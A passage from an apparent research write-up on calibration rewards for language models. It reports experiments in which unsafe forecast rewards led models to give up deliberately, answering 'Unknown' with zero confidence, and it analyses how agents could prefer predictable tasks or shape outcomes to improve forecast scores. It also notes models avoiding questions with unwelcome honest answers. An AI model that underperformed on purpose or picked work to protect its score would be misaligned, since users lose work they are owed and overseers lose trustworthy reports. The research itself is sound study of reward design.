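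The instructions told Qwen 2.5 to maximise its score, and that higher confidence would raise the score if the model was right and lower it if the model was wrong. They were the same under every reward and did not include the formula.

### Accuracy under safe and unsafe rewards

Brier-1 is the Brier reward with L = 1, which is just large enough that deliberately failing never has a higher expected reward than trying. Brier-2 doubles the forecast penalty, so deliberately failing has the higher expected reward on tasks with less than a 50% chance of success. Under Log-1, that threshold is about 65%. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct.

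| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-Modified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 16.3 | 43.6 | 27.9 |
| Correctness only | 67.4 | 42.4 | 65.7 | 42.0 |
| Brier-1 | 66.8 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 41.7 |
| Brier-2 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 28.6 |
| Log-1 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 9.5 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training on the logarithmic score alone also reduced accuracy to almost zero on every set, but the forecasts became almost perfectly calibrated. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average confidence on BigMath was 95%, but it got only 25% of the answers right. Afterwards, its confidence and accuracy were both close to zero, and its calibration error was 0.005. The same happened to Qwen 3 on HotpotQA-Modified, where accuracy fell from 31% to 1% under the Brier score and to 0.06% under the logarithmic score.

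The best evidence that the size of the penalty matters comes from pairs of rewards that differ only in that size. On DeepMath, accuracy was 40.6% under Brier-1 and 0.02% under Brier-2. It was also near zero under Log-1, but reached 43.3% when Tan and colleagues cut the weight on the logarithmic penalty from 1 to about 0.19. At that weight, failing never earns more reward than succeeding, whatever forecast the model gives. So neither asking for a confidence nor the logarithmic formula itself caused the collapse in accuracy.

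### Giving up mainly on hard questions

HotpotQA-Modified shows which questions the model gave up on. The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers. Calibration error and discrimination are calculated over all the questions.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Calibration error | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.2 | 27.3 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
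| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Brier-1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The model gave fewer correct answers when trained with Brier-2 than when trained for correctness only: 16% fewer on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. With Log-1, the drops were 68%, 85% and 90%.

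A developer could easily have missed the problem with Brier-2. During training, accuracy rose from 44% to 53% on easy questions and fell on medium and hard ones, so overall accuracy rose slightly, from 27.9% to 28.6%. Calibration and discrimination were both better than under the safe reward. The problem is visible only when accuracy is broken down by difficulty or the model is compared with one trained for correctness.

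Giving up also earned more reward, as the theory predicts. The average Brier-2 reward equals accuracy minus twice the Brier score, so it can be calculated for any of the trained models. The table compares this reward for the model trained on Brier-2 and the one trained on Brier-1.

| Questions | Trained on Brier-2 | Trained on Brier-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.180 | 0.185 |
| Medium | −0.003 | −0.043 |
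| Hard | −0.031 | −0.116 |
| All | 0.049 | 0.009 |

All of the advantage comes from the medium and hard questions. The model could have earned more by taking the strategy further and failing every hard question, since that is worth 0.

### Why DeepMath collapsed and BigMath did not

The model's starting accuracy may explain part of the difference. Under Brier-2, even a small drop in effort raises the reward when the chance of success is below 25%. Qwen 2.5 started below that level on DeepMath at every difficulty (18% on easy questions, 14% on medium and 20% on hard), but it started at 45% on BigMath's easy questions. Failing all the easy BigMath questions would still have earned slightly more reward, but small gains in accuracy also raised the reward. What the model learned from those gains may have helped it with harder problems before it gave up on them.

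Qwen 3 fits this account. It started at 33% on DeepMath and reached 69% under Brier-2, but that comparison is unreliable because many of its DeepMath answers had formatting errors. After training for correctness only, its accuracy was just 45%. With so few runs, the role of the starting point remains a conjecture.

Formatting rewards may also have contributed. Qwen 2.5 could earn up to 2.8 points for a complete, short and correctly formatted response, whether or not the answer was right. "Unknown" meets those requirements in one word, while a long attempt risked losing much of this reward by hitting the limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). The formatting rewards can't explain the collapse by themselves, because they also applied under Brier-1 and correctness only.

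Once a model has stopped attempting answers altogether, training provides little signal for improvement. If all eight answers to a question are "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, they earn the same reward, so the algorithm has no better answer to reinforce.

The results on hard BigMath questions do not fit the theory well. Under Brier-2 the model got 31.9% of them right, almost the same as the 32.3% it reached with correctness only. It earned about −0.10 per question by trying, so it would have done better by failing them all. It may have been overconfident, since its average confidence on these questions was 46%. A model can give up selectively only if it can tell which questions are hard. In HotpotQA-Modified, a missing text shows that a question is hard, but a hard maths problem may look much like an easy one. If so, a model that becomes better at judging its own chances will also become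 better at exploiting an unsafe reward.

### Losses that are not deliberate failure

Qwen 3 trained for only 200 steps on HotpotQA-Modified, and unsafe rewards reduced its correct answers less than they did for Qwen 2.5. Compared with training on correctness only, Brier-2 led to 3% fewer correct answers on easy questions, 26% fewer on medium ones and 35% fewer on hard ones. For Log-1, the reductions were 6%, 39% and 51%. As with Qwen 2.5, the losses were small on easy questions and grew with difficulty.

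But the safe reward had a smaller version of the same effect. Under Brier-1, Qwen 3 lost almost nothing on easy questions, 8% on medium ones and 11% on hard ones. The drop was larger for Qwen 2.5, which reached only 26% on DeepMath with the reward that Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues built from evenly spread confidence targets, compared with 42% when it was rewarded for correctness only. Failing never earns more than succeeding under that reward, so an incentive to fail can't be the cause.

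A more likely explanation is that these rewards offer little for progress on hard questions. On a question with a 20% chance of success, honest effort earns an average of 0.20 more than failing on purpose when the reward is for correctness only, 0.04 more under Brier-1, and about 0.02 more under the evenly spread targets. These rewards still favor effort, but so weakly that noisy training may not pick up the incentive.

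A fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a model learned to fail for reward. The comparison should include a model trained on a safe forecasting reward as well as one trained for correctness. Brier-2 still looks harmful on that stricter test. Qwen 3 answered 13.8% of the hard questions correctly under Brier-2 and 18.9% under Brier-1, while Qwen 2.5 answered 9.6% correctly under Brier-2 and 20.3% under Brier-1.

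Safe rewards also produced some forecasts that were too low. On easy BigMath questions, the Brier-1 model was right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. On hard ones, it was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of 50%. It seems to have pulled its forecasts towards the middle. Nobody was using the forecasts to set a target, so the model had nothing to gain from low ones. A developer who sees an agent beat its forecasts on easy tasks should consider whether it is also pulling them towards the middle before suspecting target-lowering.

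### Is "Unknown" a deliberate failure?

Near the end of training on unsafe rewards, Qwen 2.5 sometimes answered "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues count this as confidence reward hacking. It could also be called honest abstention, because the forecast is accurate and the user isn't misled.

The case for abstention is strongest on the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified, where both relevant texts are missing and even the model trained for correctness gets only 21% right. Many users would prefer "Unknown" to an answer that is wrong four times out of five. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say with full confidence that it lacks the information, or guess and state a confidence near 0.

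Missing information makes the low accuracy on easy questions much harder to explain, because these questions include both relevant texts. Accuracy on them was 63% after training for correctness but 20% after training with Log-1, less than half the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning. A model that abstained only when it lacked information would have kept most of its correct answers. DeepMath provides clearer evidence, since nothing has been removed from its problems. Accuracy on its easy questions was 53% after training for correctness and zero after training with either Brier-2 or Log-1.

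The Brier-2 reward also doesn't fully explain the zero on easy DeepMath questions. Under the Brier-2 formula, the Brier-1 model would have earned about 0.06 per question there, compared with 0 for giving up. A model that chose whether to try each question based on expected reward would have kept trying on some of them. The complete collapse looks more like a habit that training reinforced on most questions and then spread to the rest.

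Before reinforcement learning, though, the model could solve only 18% of the easy DeepMath questions, so only 18 of the 53 points come from giving up on questions it could already answer. The other 35 points are skill that it gained when trained for correctness and may never have acquired under Brier-2, so this larger part of the loss may be a failure to learn. Briefly training the collapsed model for correctness could test this. If accuracy returned within a few steps, the model probably still had the ability.

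Answering "Unknown" counts as deliberate failure when the model had a real chance of answering correctly, the user wanted an attempt, and the reward gave the model an incentive to give up. By that standard, at least some of the lost answers on easy questions are deliberate failures. The accurate forecast makes them less harmful, because a user who sees a confidence of 0 knows to look elsewhere. But the reward doesn't require the model to be open about giving up, since a false answer with a confidence of 0 scores the same as "Unknown".

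### Failing without a plan

Ordinary reinforcement is enough to produce this behaviour, so "deliberate" here does not mean that the model worked out the formula or intended to exploit it. At the start of training on DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 answered 16% of questions correctly, with an average confidence of 93%. Under Brier-2, a wrong answer at that confidence loses about 1.7 points, while "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 loses nothing. If the model happens to give up in one of its eight answers to a question, that answer will often score above the group's average, and training then makes giving up more common.

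Most of the available improvement came from honest reporting of confidence. The model's average reward at the start was about −1.29. Lowering its confidence to match its success rate would have raised this to about −0.11, and giving up would have added only another 0.11. Under Brier-1, an honest model with the same success rate would average about +0.03, so giving up would slightly reduce its reward. The two rewards therefore push the model in the same direction for most of the improvement and differ only near the end, when giving up raises one and lowers the other.

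Accuracy figures don't show whether a model planned to fail or merely picked up the habit. A model that planned to fail might behave differently, for example by responding to a change in the stated reward without further training. The instruction to maximise the score adds some ambiguity because it may prompt the model to reason about scoring, but Qwen 2.5 received the same instruction under the safe rewards and kept answering.

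### Accuracy under a safe reward in a larger model

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with the Brier reward at L = 1, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained one on 20,000 questions from their HotpotQA-Modified dataset, on which Tan and colleagues based theirs, and the other on 15,000 maths problems. The table compares each with a copy trained only for correctness.

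| Training and test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

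The forecasts improved a great deal, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model trained for correctness was also told to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was told to skip that analysis.

The HotpotQA test has one weakness as evidence about deliberate failure. Training included questions with missing texts, but the test questions in the table all had both relevant texts, so a model had the least reason to give up on them. The breakdown by Tan and colleagues helps address this weakness, because their Brier-1 results for Qwen 2.5 stayed within about a percentage point of the correctness-only results even on the hard questions.

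Damani and colleagues also trained models with rewards that allow hacking. Tan and colleagues say those experiments gave no concrete evidence of hacking when the model learned to answer and forecast at the same time. This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues' own results, because Brier-2 did little damage on two of their four question sets. The larger model also started with higher accuracy on maths (56% before reinforcement learning), although its test problems were different. If the starting point matters as suggested above, a more capable model is less likely to give up on a given set of questions, though it could still do so on harder ones.

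### Agents that act over many steps

Question answering covers little of what an agent does. Hathidara used two methods to train agents that state their confidence at every step of a longer task. The agent can affect the result in one method but not in the other.

In the first, called offline training, the developer records an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent attempting tasks from ALFWorld, TextWorld text adventures and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model then receives the beginning of a recording and has to give the next action and a forecast. It earns up to 0.5 for choosing the recorded action, 0.2 for correct formatting and 0.3 for a forecast that matches how the recording ended.

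The agent can't change a recorded result by acting badly, so even the logarithmic score is safe here without a reward for success. If the agent chooses a bad action, it only loses the reward for matching the recording. Hathidara tried six forecast rewards on WebShop, and all worked about equally well, with discrimination between 0.82 and 0.88.

With the standard Brier version, discrimination rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. Some of that reflects how far along the recording was, since a simple predictor using only the step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length, forecasts made after training still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while those made before training were close to chance.

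With offline training, the forecasts describe the chances of success of the untrained agent that made the recordings. They may no longer be right if later training makes the agent better or worse.

### Where the live reward stood

In the second method, online training, the agent performs the tasks itself, so it could in principle learn to fail. The reward is 1 for success plus a Brier term with a weight of 1. This is the L = 1 reward again, which is exactly at the safe threshold.

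Hathidara also added a small term that depends only on the forecasts. In the simplest of the four versions, it pays up to 0.1 for forecasts near 50%, to stop them from collapsing to 0 or 1. A short calculation shows what this does. With a chance of success p, the forecast that earns the most is no longer p but

(p + 0.2)/1.4.

For a hopeless task, this forecast is about 0.14 instead of 0. At a forecast of q, success earns 2q more than failure, so with the extra term success earns at least 0.28 more even on the hardest tasks. Under the plain reward, success on a hopeless task earns no more than failure.

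It also makes the forecasts too high. Of all steps, 5.7% belonged to successful attempts, but the forecasts that maximize this reward average about 18%. The trained agent's forecasts averaged 16%, which probably accounts for most of its remaining calibration error of 0.115. A version that instead rewarded forecasts for differing from the average for the same task had an error of 0.054.

The other two versions gave extra weight to whichever result was rarer among the six attempts at a task. If only one attempt succeeded, its forecast counted three times as much as usual. Damani and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed weight, so it doesn't guarantee that these versions are safe.

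### Did the agents keep succeeding?

On ALFWorld, as described earlier, calibration improved with all four versions while the success rate stayed close to 20%. The agent did not give up on a noticeable number of tasks it could already do.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because an agent trained without a forecasting reward did not learn to complete more tasks either. Hathidara trained this control agent with rewards only for success and formatting, and after 120 rounds it succeeded on 18.8% of attempts. The experiment therefore can't show whether a forecasting reward slows learning, and slower learning was probably a large part of the damage in Qwen 2.5 on DeepMath.

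The TextWorld results were more encouraging. With the simplest version of the reward, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, so it was learning to finish tasks while learning to forecast. On ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter agent's success rate went from 36.9% to 38.1%. On WebShop, both the trained and untrained agents succeeded on less than 2% of attempts, too few to tell whether training had an effect.

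Hathidara's comparison of attempts at the same task offers another check, because an agent that spoiled some attempts and gave low forecasts for those would become better at separating its failed attempts from its successful ones. On ALFWorld, this kind of discrimination over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no clear gain on the tasks that allowed a direct comparison. The agent improved mainly at predicting which tasks it would fail. It could do this from the first step, where overall discrimination rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

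That check would miss an agent that gave up on every attempt at certain tasks, because such an agent would also get better at telling tasks apart. Only its success rate would reveal this. The stable success rate on ALFWorld is evidence against it, but Hathidara ran each version only once, so a drop of a few percentage points could be due to chance or go unnoticed.

The live reward also did not penalize the agent for the steps it took, up to 30 per attempt. These agents therefore lacked the extra reason to give up that such a penalty creates.

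## Choosing tasks whose outcome is easy to predict

In the experiments described so far, the developer decided which tasks the agent attempted during training. An agent that picks its own work, for example from a queue of software tickets, can also improve its forecast score by picking tickets whose outcome is almost certain. It can do this while forecasting honestly and trying its best on everything it picks. Task avoidance means passing over worthwhile work because its result is hard to predict.

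### What each task is worth to the agent

An honest agent that tries its best on a ticket with chance of success p expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p). This penalty is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.0475 when the chance of success is either 95% or 5%, so if the developer rewards only forecast accuracy, near-certain failures are as attractive as near-certain successes. Suppose a queue holds ten tickets, with chances of success of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that works through all ten has an average expected penalty of about 0.17. If it takes only tickets like the first and last, its average falls to 0.0475, although it has become no better at forecasting.

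Adding a correctness reward L changes the value of a ticket to Lp − p(1 − p). If L is too small, the agent can still prefer a ticket that will almost certainly fail to one with better odds. With L = 0.5, a ticket with a 5% chance of success is worth −0.0225, which is more than any ticket with a chance between 5% and 45%. With L = 1, the value is p², so the agent's best choice is always the easiest ticket available.

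Rewarding correctness alone also favours easy tickets, but less strongly. A ticket with a 90% chance of success has 1.8 times the expected reward of one with a 50% chance. With the Brier term and L = 1, the expected rewards are 0.81 and 0.25, a ratio of 3.24.

Any reward that rules out deliberate failure also creates some preference for easy tasks. To rule it out, Tan and colleagues require the best expected reward to rise with the chance of success, p, so an agent that can choose between tasks expects more reward from the easier ones. The best expected reward is also a convex function of p. If it is 0 for a task that is certain to fail and 1 for a task that is certain to succeed, convexity means that it is at most p for any task in between, and under a strictly proper rule it is less than p.

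A developer can still choose how steep the preference is. Tan and colleagues designed a family of safe rewards, called Overconfidence-k, that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence and come closer to rewarding correctness alone as k grows. They built it to control the direction of forecasting errors, but it also affects the value of easy tasks:

| Reward | Value at p = 0.5 | Value at p = 0.9 | Ratio |
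| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 2.64 |
| Brier with L = 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| Evenly spread confidence targets | 0.15 | 0.67 | 4.37 |

The flatter rewards give the agent less reason to forecast well. Stating 0.7 when the true chance is 0.5 lowers the average reward by only about 0.005 under Overconfidence-1000, compared with 0.04 under the Brier reward.

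### A valuable ticket that loses to a trivial one

Suppose an agent can take one of two tickets. The first is to speed up a database query that delays every order. The agent has a 50% chance of success, which would be worth 3 to the company. The second is to correct a misspelled button label, which is worth 1 and has a 99% chance of success. The company should want the agent to work on the query, because its expected value is 1.5, compared with 0.99 for the label. The table shows the agent's expected reward under four reward schemes.

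| Reward | Query | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Correctness and Brier, L = 1 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| The same, all multiplied by the ticket's value | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| The same, only correctness multiplied by value | 1.25 | 0.98 |

Rewarding correctness alone already leads the agent to choose the wrong ticket, and adding the Brier term widens the gap between the two tickets' expected rewards. Multiplying the whole reward by the ticket's value helps, but not enough in this example. The agent would choose the query only if it were worth almost four times as much as the label, although the query is the better choice for the company once it is worth more than about twice as much.

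Multiplying only the correctness reward by the ticket's value works better. An honest agent's expected Brier penalty is never more than 0.25, so the agent never gives up more than 0.25 of expected value by choosing a more predictable ticket. The developer can make that loss relatively small by scaling up all the ticket values. Every value should be at least 1, because a smaller correctness reward would not rule out deliberate failure.

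The developer could also reward the agent for taking on uncertainty. Suppose earlier runs show that copies of the agent complete a certain ticket with frequency r. The developer could add r(1 − r) to the reward for attempting it. If r is accurate, the expected reward for the ticket is p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as under correctness alone. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast or the result, it affects only which ticket the agent chooses. If r is wrong, however, the agent will be drawn to tickets that look uncertain in the developer's records but aren't.

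Assigning tickets to the agent removes most of the problem, because the agent can no longer choose easy ones. It can then reduce its Brier penalty on an even-odds ticket only by getting better at the work or, if the correctness reward is too small, by failing on purpose. Group-based training methods handle assigned tickets particularly well, because subtracting the group's average reward removes the difference in reward between easy and hard tickets. If the agent chooses the ticket as its first action in an episode, one group can contain attempts at different tickets. The attempts that picked the button-label ticket will usually score above the group's average, so training will reinforce picking it.

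Even when an agent is assigned a ticket, it has some choice over what to do. If the instruction is to make the checkout page faster, the agent might compress one image, forecast a 99% chance that the page will load faster, and be right. The test for success therefore has to require a worthwhile improvement.

### Easy cases in psychology, job training and surgery

John Atkinson proposed a very similar formula for people in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior* (1957). He assumed that success is more satisfying on harder tasks, so its appeal is 1 − p, where p is the chance of success. Multiplying the two gives p(1 − p). He also assumed that failure is more embarrassing on easier tasks, which makes the expected embarrassment p(1 − p) as well. A person whose hope of success is stronger than their fear of failure should therefore like tasks with even odds best. Someone whose fear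 is stronger should like them least and prefer very easy or very hard ones. The expected Brier penalty follows the same curve, although the person is avoiding embarrassment and the agent is avoiding a loss of reward.

The evidence supports the first half of Atkinson's prediction better than the second. In a 1960 experiment, Atkinson and George Litwin let students throw rings at a peg from any distance. Students with a strong wish to achieve and little test anxiety tended to choose middle distances. Anxious students did so less often, but they did not crowd to the two extremes, contrary to the formula. Curiosity may be part of the reason. In experiments Yaacov Trope published in 1975, people preferred tests that would reveal more about their own ability, and a test with even odds often does.

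Institutions can have stronger reasons to pick easy cases, because their funding or reputation depends on measured results. Under the US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, local agencies could earn bonuses for the share of their trainees who found work. Critics said that agencies enrolled people who would have found jobs anyway, a practice known as cream-skimming. Kathryn Anderson, Richard Burkhauser and Jennie Raymond (1993) studied the programme in Tennessee and found that selection accounted for part of its high placement rate. But James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber (1996) found that caseworkers at a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured applicants with poorer job prospects because they cared about whom they helped, even though this hurt the centre's figures. An AI agent trained only through reward may have no similar motive to take on harder tasks.

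In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations. Surgeons could lower their death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. When Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania doctors, 63% of the heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in these two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. They included everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated, so surgeons could not improve the results by turning patients away. After publication, bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose and sicker patients had worse outcomes. An earlier study of New York by Eric Peterson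 and colleagues (1998) had found no sign that elderly patients were losing access to surgery, so the size of the effect is open to dispute.

Both states adjusted the published death rates for how ill the patients were, much as the bonus r(1 − r) adjusts for a ticket's difficulty. But a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that the formula leaves out, and an agent that has read a ticket closely could similarly know more about its difficulty than the developer's estimate reflects. A developer can apply the method that Dranove and colleagues used by judging an agent on what happens to every ticket in the queue, including those it never picked.

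### The dark room

A well-known objection to Karl Friston's free-energy theory in neuroscience concerns the same incentive. According to the theory, living things act to minimise surprise over time. Surprise here is −ln of the probability that an organism's internal model gives to what it senses, which is the logarithmic score from the first section. Critics asked why animals don't then find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in it would ever surprise them.

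Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark (2012) replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on what the organism expects. Evolution has given animals models in which they are fed, warm and active. A starving animal in a dark room is in a state that is very improbable under its model, so it leaves. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone (2020) objected that this reply makes the theory too flexible, because a theorist can explain any behaviour by supposing that the animal expected to behave that way.

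This reply doesn't help much when training a forecasting agent. The Brier score measures only surprise about whether the task succeeded, and it includes no built-in expectation that the agent will do useful work. The developer has to add that through the correctness reward. Even then, the agent scores best by choosing the easiest ticket, unless the reward also reflects each ticket's value.

A second reply is that an agent may accept surprise now to learn and be less surprised later. This reply holds if the agent cares about later episodes and will face similar tasks again. If training rewards each episode separately, the agent gains nothing by accepting surprise in one episode to reduce it in later ones.

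A third reply is that disruptions are hard to avoid for long. In *SMiRL*, Glen Berseth and colleagues (2021) trained agents to seek familiar states in video games where things kept going wrong. With no other reward, the agents learned to clear rows in Tetris and dodge fireballs in Doom, because losing control of the game led to unfamiliar states. Assigned work can have a similar effect on a forecasting agent. If the agent can't avoid a ticket it has even odds of completing, raising its chance of success to 95% cuts its expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.0475. Rewarding forecast accuracy then encourages competence, unless the agent can score even better by failing on purpose.

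### What models choose when they have a choice

No published experiment has tested whether rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts leads it to choose more predictable tasks, though existing experiments cover parts of the question.

Barkan and colleagues offered models programming contracts and found that models can act on their self-forecasts when choosing work. In each of 512 trials, a model considered nine contracts in a row, with its earlier decisions and results in view. The model could do half of the tasks, so accepting all of them or declining all of them earned nothing on average. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would have earned 50 cents per contract.

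By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. Being choosier let it benefit from the limited self-knowledge it already had, though it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made roughly zero profit. Given their own estimates of success, all the models chose roughly as a somewhat risk-averse agent maximising expected utility would. The contracts paid for success, however, and the models received no training during the experiment.

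Training for calibration can give agents the self-knowledge that task avoidance requires, as it did for Hathidara's agents. After offline training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before. A user would want this information when deciding what to delegate, but an agent that can choose its tasks could also use it to protect its score.

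The closest test of avoidance during training let a model decline assigned questions. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on maths problems with the confidence targets described earlier, under which "I don't know" earns 0. The model learned to decline too often, even when the target was zero, where a wrong answer carried no penalty and declining could never earn more than answering, and its accuracy often fell below that of a model trained for correctness. A habit of declining can therefore spread to cases where declining doesn't earn more, though this result doesn't show that the model was looking for predictable questions.

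Other researchers have measured which tasks models pick without any special reward. In Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other, and then had to carry out their choice. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

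Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the models could also be responding to their chance of success. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of getting all the conversions right in a list of 80 and a 20% chance in a list of 160. A longer list of metaphors doesn't add this risk, because metaphors don't have a single right answer. The models' choices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

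The same study also found that when models chose which of two questions to answer, they tended to avoid those whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The size of the effect corresponds to choosing such a question about one time in seven when the alternative is otherwise similar. A user who saw only the answers would not notice this pattern.

Developers' own tests give little sign that recent models generally prefer easy work. According to *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had a weak preference for easier tasks. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's pre-release tests, describes an experiment in which the company offered models pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks and asked them to complete the one they preferred. The models tended to choose the harder task, and this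 tendency appeared to grow with capability.

In that test, harder tasks were usually also more novel and complex, and Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a more controlled test of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The test varied a task's difficulty while keeping its other features the same. The model slightly preferred harder tasks, but the preference weakened for the hardest ones.

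Claude Mythos Preview disliked simple, well-defined tasks, which usually have the most predictable outcomes. A reward for accurate forecasts would encourage the opposite preference. The model's ranking of tasks by preference had a correlation of only 0.48 with its ranking of them by how helpful it thought they were. An agent that chooses its own tasks might therefore leave useful, routine ones undone for reasons unrelated to calibration.

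Experimenters could test the theory directly by training three copies of a model, the first for correctness alone, the second with the Brier reward at L = 1, and the third for accuracy alone. Each copy would choose tickets during training. Afterwards, all three would choose one task from each of several pairs. The experimenters would already have measured each task's success rate by assigning it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separated choosing tasks from doing them, recording choices on 1,500 pairs of tasks in one experiment and having models carry out individual tasks in another. If the theory is right, the second copy should choose easy tasks more often than the first, and the third should favor both very easy and very hard tasks.

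### Rewards for intermediate difficulty

Some training methods have models write their own practice tasks and reward them for avoiding very predictable ones. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model both to propose short programming puzzles and to solve them, while a Python program checked the answers. The solver role earned 1 for a correct answer. To score a proposal, the model attempted the new puzzle several times. The proposal earned 0 if the attempts all succeeded or all failed, and 1 minus the success rate otherwise.

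Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, but the formula favours puzzles that are fairly hard. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5. Very hard puzzles are a gamble, because eight failures earn nothing. For a puzzle with success chance p and n attempts, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which for eight attempts is highest at a success chance of about 26%. The table compares it with the expected rewards for forecasting.

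| Chance of success | Accuracy only | Correctness and Brier, L = 1 | *Absolute Zero* proposer, eight attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The proposer earns no reward for puzzles that the solver always or never solves, because such puzzles teach the solver little. An agent that fills its training with tickets whose outcome is nearly certain would therefore also learn more slowly. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that harder practice can be useful. When two 7-billion-parameter models trained only on puzzles they wrote themselves, their average maths scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although these gains don't show how much the difficulty reward contributed.

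*R-Zero* (2025) splits the work between two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. As *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) sets out the formula, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|m − ½|,

where m is the share of the Solver's attempts that give its most common answer. The reward is 1 if half of the attempts agree, 0.2 if 90% agree and 0 if all of them do. If the most common answer is also the right one, m is the Solver's chance of success, and the Challenger does best with exactly the questions on which an honest forecaster expects the largest Brier penalty.

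However, the Solver's answers can agree and still be wrong. If the Solver always gets a question wrong in the same way, the Challenger earns nothing, as if the question were easy. A badly worded question can also earn the full reward because it splits the Solver's answers. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* says uncertainty is often an unreliable guide to which questions teach a model to use tools. *Agent0* (2025) combines an uncertainty reward with a reward for questions that lead the solving agent to use tools more often.

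A developer could combine this kind of task selection with forecast training by keeping the two rewards separate. One model would choose the tasks and be rewarded for picking ones of suitable difficulty. A second model would attempt every task it was given. Only the second model would be rewarded for accurate forecasts, and it would have no direct way to improve its forecast score by choosing easier tasks. The separation is weaker when a single model plays both roles, as in *Absolute Zero*, because what it learns in one role can affect what it does in the other.

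## Forecasters who influence the result they predict

An agent that picks easy tasks improves its forecast score without changing the chance of success on any task. Other forecasters change that chance, because somebody reacts to the forecast or because the forecaster then works harder or less hard. One task can have several fixed points, meaning forecasts that are accurate once stated. People who forecast results they control have rarely been caught failing on purpose, but the studies gave them little reason to.

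### Two accurate forecasts for one task

Suppose a developer gives an agent ten minutes for a task if it forecasts less than a 50% chance of success, and two hours otherwise. With ten minutes the agent succeeds 10% of the time, and with two hours 70% of the time. Write f(q) for the chance of success after the agent has stated q. At a fixed point f(q) = q, so this task has two:

| Forecast | Chance of success | Expected Brier penalty | Expected reward with L = 1 |
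| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
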